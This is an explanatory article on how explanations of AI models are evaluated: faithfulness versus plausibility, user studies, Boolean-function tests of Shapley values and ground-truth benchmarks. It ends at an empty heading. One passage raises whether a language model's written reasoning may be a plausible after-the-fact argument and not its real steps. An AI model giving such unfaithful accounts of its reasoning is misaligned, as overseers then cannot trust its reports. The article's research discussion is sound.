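# Evaluating explanations of AI models: simplified tasks, known answers, functional metrics and pass-or-fail grades

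## What an explanation of an AI model is and why its quality is hard to test

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produces its outputs. This is hard partly because models are so large. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs some ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture. A full printout of those operations would be a complete explanation, but nobody could use it, so any explanation that a person can understand has to leave out nearly all of the model.

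*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms people can understand. An explanation method takes a model, or one of its outputs, and produces an explanation. Local explanations concern a single output, such as a decision to refuse a loan, while global explanations describe the model as a whole.

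Not every model needs explaining. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting post by postal code, which people let machines do without asking for an explanation. They trace the need for explanations to goals that nobody can specify completely. A bank, for example, may want its loan model to be fair but be unable to list everything that fairness rules out. Because it cannot test for every kind of unfairness, it examines how the model reaches its decisions.

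A toy loan model makes it easy to compare different kinds of explanation. Its four yes-or-no inputs are whether the applicant has a high income (A), a clean credit record (B), a guarantor who promises to repay if the applicant does not (C), and an address in a particular postcode (D). The model approves a loan exactly when the applicant has a high income and at least one of a clean record and a guarantor, written A ∧ (B ∨ C) in logical notation. Postcode has no effect. Six of the sixteen combinations of inputs lead to approval.

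Applicant 1 has a high income, a clean record and no guarantor, and lives in the postcode (A=1, B=1, C=0, D=1). Applicant 2 is the same but has a guarantor (A=1, B=1, C=1, D=1). The model approves both.

### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. For Applicant 1, a sensible attribution splits the credit for the approval between income and the clean record, and gives zero to the missing guarantor and the postcode. The right numbers for Applicant 2 are less obvious, because the record and the guarantor can substitute for each other. When the input is a picture, the features are usually pixels or patches, and a heatmap shows their scores as colours. LIME, a well-known attribution method, makes many small changes to an input, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Occlusion methods cover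 one part of a picture after another and measure how much the output changes.

Rules and decision trees describe the model as a series of conditions. The rule "if income is high and the record is clean, approve" explains the decision on Applicant 1 and holds for everyone who meets its conditions, but it leaves out people who qualify through a guarantor. A tree can cover every applicant and so describe the loan model completely. In this tree, low income leads to refusal, high income with a clean record leads to approval, and the remaining cases depend on whether the applicant has a guarantor. Neural networks can rarely be described so simply. DeepRED turns deep networks into trees that stay close to the original network, but Gilpin and colleagues warn that these trees can become quite large.

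Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. The model would have refused Applicant 1 if the applicant's record had been poor. The same change would make no difference to Applicant 2, who has a guarantor. The only single change that would make the model refuse Applicant 2 is a low income. Counterfactuals are perhaps most useful to people the model has refused. Someone with a high income, a poor record and no guarantor can learn that finding a guarantor would be enough to get the loan.

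An explanation can also be a plain sentence, such as "approved because income is high and the record is clean". Some systems produce these sentences with a separate text generator that runs after the model has made its decision. Developers train this generator on explanations written by people. Large language models can write out reasoning step by step before giving an answer.

Accounts of a network's internal computation describe what its parts do. In a neural version of the loan model, one unit might become active when the applicant has a clean record or a guarantor, and another might combine that signal with income. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial language model from Anthropic. A newer technique, introduced in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026),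 turns a model's activations (the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output) into readable text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the method, in which two copies of the model train together. One writes a description z of an activation h, and the other has to rebuild h from z alone. Training minimises the average squared distance between h and the rebuilt version, so it favours descriptions that carry enough information to recover the original numbers.

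Explainability research has moved towards studying the inside of the network. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with explanations based on concepts that a model represents internally, 19% with mechanistic interpretability (the study of internal computations) and 18% with feature attributions and heatmaps. In practice, however, about 71% of the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered the paper's questionnaire had used feature attribution.

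### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two separate senses. Faithfulness, also called correctness or fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers regularly confuse the two, often without saying which one they are measuring.

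The loan model shows that a convincing explanation may not be faithful, and vice versa. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives, as an example of an unfaithful explanation, one that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. A loan officer would probably accept that reason, since lenders do care about steady jobs, even though the toy model has no such input. Suppose a different bank's model had learned to refuse people by postcode. A faithful explanation of its refusals would name the postcode, which would look wrong to the same officer despite telling them something very important about the model.

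Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case. Text generators trained on human-written explanations are an obvious source of such explanations, because the training rewards sentences that resemble what a person would write. The same worry applies to the reasoning that language models write out when they answer a question. In March 2025, Anthropic asked whether Claude's written reasoning shows the steps it took to reach an answer or is sometimes a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion.

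Explanations read directly from a model's activations can also be wrong. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, natural language autoencoders make verifiably false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training does not lower the rate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description of the model as deciding to soften bad news, which is plausible but could be unfaithful. The paper calls for checks that can refute an explanation, instead of relying on whether it sounds right to a reader.

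Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could grade explanations for faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about ground truth, the explanation known to be correct. If a model had one, it would itself be the explanation, and there would be little left to research. Evaluators can compare ordinary predictions with the right answers, but they usually have no right answers for explanations. Their own expectations can tell them whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful.

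This is why a strange-looking explanation is so hard to interpret. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) lays out the possibilities for a heatmap. If it looks odd, the method has either misdescribed a sound model or correctly described a flawed one, and a viewer can't tell which from the heatmap. If it looks sensible, model and method may both be sound, or both may have flaws that happen to cancel out. A viewer who goes by appearance draws the right conclusion in only one of these four cases, when model and method are both sound.

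An odd heatmap can result from a faulty explanation method or a faulty model. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes two image classifiers that both recognised horses accurately. The heatmap for a deep neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while the heatmap for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where there was no horse. That corner held a tag naming the picture's source, and about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset carried one. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" dropped sharply, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from car to horse. These tests showed that the odd heatmap was correct and that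 the older classifier was relying on the tag.

Changing the input settled the matter. The neural network's heatmaps for horses looked sensible, but an automated analysis of its heatmaps later showed that it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the pictures. The team had missed this flaw when looking through the maps by eye.

A method can also have the opposite fault and produce convincing pictures that show nothing in particular about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, which destroys what the network has learned. The heatmaps from a popular method called Guided BackProp did not change, so what made them look persuasive had little to do with the trained model.

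*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and Liccardi, 2020) suggests that people do not make up for this with care or experience. Participants could not identify defective models from feature attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

An explanation can score poorly because of a flaw in the test. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a language model wrote explanations of what activates particular internal features of a network, and a second language model judged them against reference labels. The researchers reviewed 100 explanations that had scored zero. They attributed only 27% of the zeros to clear mistakes by the explaining model, 43.5% to poor reference labels, 11% to errors by the judge, and 18% to features that are active so rarely that there were too few examples to describe them.

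Researchers still do not fully agree on what makes an explanation faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) contrasts the view that an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation uses the highlighted material with the view that it is faithful when removing that material lowers the model's score. They disagree partly because a heatmap does not come with a statement of what its highlights mean. A bright patch might mean "the model's output would change without this" or "the model's computation uses this". These two readings can give different answers for Applicant 2's guarantor, so the evaluator has to choose one before testing the explanation.

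A bad model can have a faithful explanation, and improving the model does not reliably make its explanations more faithful, or vice versa. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments on image models trained so that their explanations would match the evidence people consider relevant. The explanations' plausibility rose more consistently than their fidelity. One training objective made models more robust against misleading shortcuts but lowered the fidelity score of their explanations.

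### Three levels of evaluation

Most discussions of how to test explanations start from a three-level scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. Tests at each lower level require fewer resources but are further from real use.

The top level is application-grounded evaluation, which tests explanations with real users on real tasks. For a loan model, a bank might give its own officers a batch of contested refusals, some with explanations and some without, and count how many wrongful refusals they catch in each group. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this the strongest evidence because it tests what the system was built to do. They also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how well human-written explanations help other people with the same task.

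Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations with people, but gives them a simplified task. Volunteers without special training might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation). These experiments cost less than paying loan officers or doctors and can include many more participants. However, the experimenter has to assume that the simplified task preserves what matters about the real one.

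Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. It measures a formal quantity, such as the number of rules in a rule list or the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy or the type of model, but they allow exceptions when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Without that validation, showing that a new method produces shorter rule lists does not show that the lists are better explanations.

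The two authors suggested finding out which proxies suit which uses by building a large table, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, and looking for patterns in it. They conceded that this would take a lot of work, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

The scheme is a sound guide to usefulness, but the order of its levels is misleading for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the heatmap looked sensible, and they would make better decisions. The system would pass a top-level test even though its heatmaps revealed nothing about how the model reached any answer. Tests with real users therefore cannot establish whether an explanation is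 true of the model. Evaluators need to validate faithfulness metrics too, but against models whose workings they already know.

User studies can also fail to measure even how useful an explanation is. They commonly compare a new explanation with no explanation at all. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness, so a better result than no explanation is weak evidence. Comparing the new explanation with a deliberately empty or wrong one would be a better test.

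### How researchers evaluate in practice

Nauta and colleagues made the fullest count for the early years, examining 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Quantitative tests appeared in 58% and user studies in 22%. About sixteen papers, 23% of those with user studies, recruited domain experts. The share relying on anecdotes alone was falling by the end of the period, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%.

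The 58% is weak evidence of thorough testing, because many of those papers measured only one property of their explanations. Often that property was plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people already expected.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed 617 papers from 2023 and 2024 and found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. A language model read the papers and answered fixed questions about each one. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The earlier review found user studies in 22% of its papers, but the difference is not good evidence of a decline because the two reviews covered different conferences and selected papers differently.

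Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms suggesting that people took part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run a human study. This share is best read as a minimum, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not the word "study", and so would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". The team points out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to just 7%.

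Many of the 128 studies recruited college students to judge tools meant for specialists such as doctors or pilots, and some compared the new explanation with an alternative that had obvious grammatical or logical errors. Thirteen did not report how many people took part.

Metrics that need no participants are more common. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that introduce or use them and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by what they compute. The choice of metric matters because different explanation methods can give conflicting accounts of the same model output, and someone has to decide which to believe.

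People who use these methods often have no settled way to judge an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. The most common check, used by 15 of them, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which again tests plausibility. Four had run a user study. Eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 15 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty in their work.

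## Testing explanation methods on Boolean functions

A Boolean function has one or more inputs and an output, each of which is 0 or 1. The loan model is a Boolean function with four inputs, so there are only sixteen possible applicants. An evaluator can list them all beside the model's decisions in a truth table, calculate importance exactly under any definition, and then check the software's results against the exact values. Image classifiers do not allow this, so when a heatmap doesn't match someone's definition of importance, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the definition or in the approximations used by the software to estimate it.

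Small Boolean functions are therefore the simplest canonical tasks, which are standard problems built so that evaluators know the correct explanation. The correct explanation still depends on how "important" is defined, and three reasonable definitions give partly different answers for Applicant 1, who has a high income (A) and a clean record (B) but no guarantor (C). The calculations below treat all sixteen applicants as equally likely.

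### Three definitions, one applicant

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. For Applicant 1, the high income and clean record together form one, because the model approves everyone with A=1 and B=1. Neither is enough alone, because the model rejects people with a high income but a poor record and no guarantor, and people with a clean record but a low income. The set {A, B} is minimal, meaning that dropping either feature loses the guarantee. It is also the only minimal sufficient reason for this approval, because lacking a guarantor never helps an applicant and the postcode has no effect.

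*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) pairs this yes-or-no check with a count of how often the output stays the same when some of the applicant's values are fixed and the rest take every possible combination. As a share of all combinations, this count is 3/8 for Applicant 1 with nothing fixed, 3/4 with income fixed, and 1 with income and record fixed. A set of fixed values is a sufficient reason exactly when its share is 1.

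Under the second, cruder definition, a feature scores 1 if flipping it alone changes the output and 0 if it does not. Applicant 1 would lose the loan with a low income or a poor record, but not by gaining a guarantor or moving house, so the scores are (1, 1, 0, 0). The sufficient reason contains the same two features, but the two definitions give different results for Applicant 2, whose record and guarantor can replace each other.

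The third definition, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In explainability the features are the players. The worth v(S) of a set of features S is the model's average output over all inputs that share the applicant's values on S. With n features in a set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

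The first bracket is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly the members of S come before feature i. The second is the change in the average output when i is added to the features already known. So the formula is equivalent to revealing the applicant's values one by one, recording how much each changes the average output, and averaging those changes over every possible order.

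For Applicant 1 the postcode never moves the average, so it scores 0 and drops out of the calculation. That leaves eight averages: v(∅) = 3/8, v(A) = 3/4, v(B) = 1/2, v(C) = 1/4, v(A,B) = 1, v(A,C) = 1/2, v(B,C) = 1/2 and v(A,B,C) = 1. The value of v(C) is 1/4 because, among people without a guarantor, only those with both a high income and a clean record get the loan. Three features can appear in six orders:

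| Order of revealing | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 3/8 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| B, A, C | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| C, B, A | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5/12 | 7/24 | −1/12 |

The contributions in each row add up to 5/8, which is the actual output of 1 minus the average output of 3/8. The Shapley values add up to the same total. A single order is not enough because a feature's contribution depends on its position. A clean record, for example, adds 1/8 when it comes first and 1/2 when it comes last. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses the same function, at an input like Applicant 2's, to prove that such contributions can grow or shrink as other features become known.

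*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) states that the Shapley value is the only way of scoring features that has four properties together. The scores add up to the total to be explained. Features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores. If one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. A feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero. This last property applies to the postcode but not to the missing guarantor, which scores −1/12 despite belonging to no minimal sufficient reason.

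Comparing Applicant 1 with one other person at a time helps explain that negative score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines this variant, called baseline Shapley, which gives the features outside S the values of one fixed reference input. Against a reference applicant with a low income, a poor record and no guarantor, Applicant 1's scores are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. Against someone with a high income, a poor record and a guarantor, they are 0, 1/2, −1/2 and 0. The ordinary Shapley values are the averages of these scores over all sixteen possible references. The guarantor's −1/12 comes entirely from references who have a guarantor and a poor record. If such a person has a high income, they get the loan only because of the guarantor. If their income is low, removing the guarantor changes the decision only in orders that first switch income to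 Applicant 1's high value.

### The case against Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use sufficient reasons as the standard. They call a feature relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In their view, a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant, and no irrelevant feature should rank above a relevant one.

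Their simplest counterexample is a switch, (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x3), in which x1 decides whether the output copies x2 or x3. At the input (1, 0, 1), the output copies x2, which is 0. Here x3 is irrelevant but scores 1/8. At (1, 1, 1), x1 is relevant because x1 and x2 together guarantee the output, yet it scores exactly 0. Learning x1 raises the average output by 1/4 if only x2 is already known and lowers it by 1/4 if only x3 is, and the two effects cancel.

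The pair then tested all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables at all sixteen inputs. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero score for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. In 11.9%, a relevant feature scored zero for at least one input.

These percentages make wrong rankings look more common than they are, because a function counts even if the ranking is wrong for just one of its sixteen inputs. Counted by input, rankings were wrong in 105,184 of 1,048,576 cases, or about 10%. In the loan model, the missing guarantor gets a score it should not have by this standard, but no irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for any of the sixteen applicants.

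In more than 1,500 cases, every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one. In one of these cases, the function returns 1 whenever its first input is 1. When the first input is 0, it returns 0 if exactly one of the other three inputs differs from the pattern (0, 0, 1), and 1 otherwise. At the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the output is 1, and the last three features form the only minimal sufficient reason. Each of them scores about 0.120, while the irrelevant first feature scores about −0.172.

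The first feature scores −0.172 because learning that it is 0 rules out the half of the inputs on which an output of 1 was certain. This lowers the average output by 3/16 if nothing else is known, by 1/4 if one or two of the other features are known, and by nothing if all three are. These four situations carry equal weight, so the score is −(3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = −11/64. The first feature comes top only because the ranking ignores signs. Sorting the scores from most positive to most negative, to find what favoured the output, would put it last.

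In the same paper, Huang and Marques-Silva separately tested SHAP, the best-known tool of this kind, which estimates Shapley values from samples. They trained decision trees on six datasets with between six and ten yes-or-no features, few enough to calculate the exact values, and gave SHAP uniformly sampled data so that both calculations rested on the same assumptions. SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.53%. For more than 70% of the inputs, it put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order. These errors matter even to readers who reject the sufficiency standard, because the exact values are what SHAP is meant to estimate. However, the SHAP package offers several estimators, and the 2023 figure may not apply to all of them.

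In later papers, the same group argues that these problems are not limited to yes-or-no models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) names the case in which an irrelevant feature has the highest score. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports misleading scores in publicly available classifiers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to models with numerical outputs, including ones whose output cannot jump when the input changes slightly.

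Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) review this work in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* and give a compact example. A model has two yes-or-no inputs and a numerical output. If the first input is 1, the output is 1. If the first input is 0, the output is 3/2 when the second input is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, and changing the second has no effect while the first stays at 1. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for the first input and 1/4 for the second. Learning the first input raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if the second is still unknown, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if the second is already known, so these two contributions cancel.

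This example is more damaging than the loan model's −1/12 because the score depends on the exact numbers the model returns for people quite unlike the one whose output is being explained. Changing 3/2 to another value would give the first feature a nonzero score without changing how the model treats inputs that start with 1. Averaging the model's numbers makes sense if they are amounts of money, but not if they are arbitrary codes for categories, as with a classifier that labels its classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. Renumbering those classes can change how the features rank.

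### Changing the game

The group no longer argues that explainability should give up Shapley values altogether. *The Explanation Game* (2025) rejects the existing scores for uses that demand rigour, but keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the quantity v in it. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* does the same. The new v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. For Applicant 1, v(S) is 1 only when S contains both income and record, so the scores are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. By design, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and renumbering the classes does not change the scores.

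Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) acknowledge in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* that the new scores have a weakness too. A set of features that almost guarantees the output counts for no more than one that guarantees nothing. Their proposed remedy looks at the minimal changes to the input that alter the output, and credits a feature for the changes that holding it fixed would block.

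In a three-feature example from that paper, any two features are sufficient for the output and no single one is, so the all-or-nothing version gives each feature 1/3. But there is one way to change the output by altering only features 1 and 2, four by altering only features 1 and 3, and two by altering only features 2 and 3. Applying the paper's definition to these counts gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1, which ranks feature 3 first and feature 2 last. Researchers who agree about what makes a feature relevant can therefore disagree about how important it is.

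Létoffé and colleagues also compared the ordinary SHAP tool with nuSHAP, their own tool for the sufficiency-based scores, on eleven datasets. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. They concluded that there was essentially no correlation, but their averages are more mixed, with agreement of 0.84 on iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, about 0.7 on a small logic dataset and 0.0 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Low agreement may also arise because the two tools estimate different quantities. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so in that case a "guarantee" means that the sample contained no counterexample.

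### Do Shapley values measure something else?

Even if all of these calculations are correct, they are evidence against Shapley values only on the assumption that a feature outside every minimal sufficient reason should score zero. A Shapley value describes how a feature moves the expected output away from the average, and lacking a guarantor lowers the chance of approval for anyone whose record is still unknown. The −1/12 would therefore be useful to a loan officer who wanted to know what had counted against Applicant 1, but misleading to one who wanted to know what the approval was based on.

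Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate part of this reply. They quote an early paper on Shapley scores for predictions, which said that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a contribution of 0. That is true if "influence" means moving the average output for some set of known features, but most people would take it to mean making a difference to this applicant's decision, and in that sense the claim is false. The critics are right that the usual description of the scores is misleading, though the scores themselves may be sound.

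Other standards are more favourable to Shapley values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* considers notices that give an applicant a fixed number of reasons for a decision. It grades them by a correlation based on how far the model's score drops when sets of factors switch to their reference values, and proves that the best notices by this criterion name the factors with the largest baseline Shapley contributions. Yet a ranking by baseline Shapley scores, though the best possible by this criterion, can badly violate the sufficiency standard. Applicant 1's income scores 0 against the reference applicant with a high income, a poor record and a guarantor, even though nobody gets a loan without a high income.

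*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) offers a more modest defence. It counts an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model could be more than the output alone does, and proves that SHAP explanations meet this standard for decision trees of limited depth, given enough data points. The proof relies on the scores adding up to the output minus the model's average output, which lets anyone with the output and the scores calculate that average. Knowing the average gives information about the model, but it isn't evidence that the scores rank the features in the right order.

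### From truth tables to learned models

One counterexample on a four-variable function is enough to refute the claim that a method never credits irrelevant features, and anyone can check it with pencil and paper. The failure rates are much harder to use. The survey of 65,536 functions gives every function equal weight, including many that nobody would train. In the six small decision trees that Huang and Marques-Silva trained on real datasets, the share of inputs with an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%, which is too wide a spread to support a sensible guess about the rate for a large model.

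Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables and more than four billion of five. Huang and Marques-Silva put the practical limit for a single function's truth table at between 30 and 40 variables, and a thumbnail image has more pixels than that. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* calls exact Shapley values completely unrealistic for the complex classifiers in many practical applications.

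Sufficient reasons can also be hard to compute. In the July 2026 talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva listed the types of model for which researchers could compute them by 2022. Decision trees were easy, random forests were hard in theory but manageable in practice, and neural networks were hard in both. For some logical circuits, an efficient algorithm exists for ordinary Shapley values, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt one exists. A score that was zero for all the irrelevant features and no others would also show which features are relevant, so computing it would be at least as hard. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about scoring the facts behind the answer to a database query.

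An evaluator who uses Boolean functions should therefore fix the definition of importance and the distribution of inputs before running any tests. The distribution matters because if none of a bank's applicants had a guarantor, the missing guarantor's Shapley value would go from −1/12 to 0, even though the model had not changed. It also makes sense to compare a tool's output with the exact value it is meant to estimate before comparing it with a rival definition, since a bad estimate and a bad definition need different fixes. To have known answers for a neural network, researchers must build in the rule themselves, either by setting the network's weights by hand or by putting the rule into its training data.

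## Building datasets whose correct explanation is known

Most benchmarks put the rule into the training data, because any kind of network can learn from data. Researchers invent a rule, generate examples that follow it and train an ordinary model on them. If the model learns the rule, a correct explanation of its outputs should point to the features in the rule. For a neural version of the loan model, the whole test would have six steps:

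1. Choose the rule that produces the labels, here A ∧ (B ∨ C).
2. Generate applicants at random, each with the relevant features (income, record and guarantor) and an irrelevant one (postcode), and label them by the rule.
3. Train a network on these applicants.
4. Check that the network uses the rule, for example by changing one feature at a time in new applicants and seeing whether the decision changes exactly when it should.
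5. Run the explanation methods on the network's decisions.
6. Compare each explanation with the known answer.

Researchers can make the comparison in the last step in several ways. With pictures, they often keep only the highest-scoring pixels and measure their overlap with the planted object, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. They can also add up how much of the heatmap's total score falls on the object. They use rank measures to check whether the truly important features come first, and distance measures to calculate how far apart the explanation and the known answer are when both are treated as lists of numbers. One distance measure, the earth mover's distance, depends on how much of the heatmap's score must be moved to match the object, and how far, so a near miss gives a smaller distance than a bright patch in the opposite corner.

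These measures can disagree about the same heatmap. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a heatmap that scores every pixel of the relevant object 1, every pixel of an irrelevant object 0.8 and the background almost 0. The overlap is perfect because the cut-off keeps only the relevant object. Yet the irrelevant object holds 24% of the total score, which a user looking at the heatmap would notice.

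### From equations to pictures

Cortez and Embrechts published one of the first tests of this kind in 2013, using tables of numbers. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) describes the simplest version, which labels each example with a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Dx_D, and treats the weights as the known importances. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the first feature should count twice as much as the second and four times as much as the third. The drawback is that every example gets the same importances. In the loan model, a guarantor matters for someone with a high income and a poor record but not for someone with a low income, and no single set of weights can express that.

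Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, looked for answers specific to each case. They began with what they call canonical equations, which define each class as briefly as possible. Their smallest dataset has 54 loan applicants. For applicants with a job, the equation is

f = 8(x₁ − 2)² + 3x₂³ − x₃⁴ + 4

and the lender accepts anyone with f of at least 32. Here x₁ runs from 3 to 5 with time in the job, x₂ from 0 to 3 with credit score, and x₃ from 0 to 3 with the share of income that goes on debts. Someone with one to three years in a job (4), a credit score between 580 and 650 (1) and debts that take 25% to 50% of income (1) gets 32 + 3 − 1 + 4 = 38 and the loan. If debts took 50% to 75%, the total would be 23 and the lender would refuse.

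The equation gives the correct decision but not three correct importance scores. To get the scores, Amiri and colleagues adapted the last step of LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on made-up cases. They instead fitted a linear model to similar cases from the dataset and used its coefficients as the known answer.

The network classified all 54 applicants correctly, but LIME put the three features in the right order only 18% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time, since three features have six possible orders. The researchers traced LIME's poor results to its made-up cases, which included values that no applicant could have.

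They also found a setting that improved the scores without improving the explanations. When both procedures used only 5 neighbouring cases, LIME's average closeness to the known answer was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 0.47 for 25 cases and 0.41 for 50. With so few cases, between a third and a half of the reference coefficients for each feature were zero, and LIME's coefficients happened to be closer to zero than to the proper values. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that the approach ties the benchmark to one method and assumes that the kind of answer LIME gives is right.

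More recent tabular datasets record the correct explanation while generating the labels. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) divides 10,000 examples with 48 features into groups, labels each group by one of up to twelve rules, and stores the features that produced each label. The score combines the share of those features that an explanation finds, the share of wrong features it avoids, and how well it ranks the features. Moustafa also tested the score by adding errors to the stored features and checking that it fell as the errors increased. Other benchmarks could easily copy this check.

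Researchers had long used the location of the labelled object in a photograph as a stand-in for the correct explanation. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point out that image classifiers can fail to recognise a cow on a beach, which suggests that they rely partly on grass. A heatmap that marks the grass would then be faithful to the classifier but score lower. The object is also in the middle of many photographs, so a method that always marks the centre scores well.

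CLEVR-XAI avoids both problems by asking questions about computer-generated scenes. Each of its 10,000 pictures shows three to ten solid shapes at random places on a grey surface, and a network trained on similar scenes answers the questions. For a question such as "what colour is the small metal cube?", the correct explanation is the set of pixels that show the cube. A different question about the same picture has a different correct explanation, so a method cannot succeed by marking everything that looks like an object. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones that may involve counting or comparing several.

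According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was among the best methods on this benchmark. LRP passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Samek, one of the benchmark's creators, had helped develop LRP. The result may still be right, but his involvement is a good reason to look for confirmation from other groups' benchmarks.

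### Checking what the model learned

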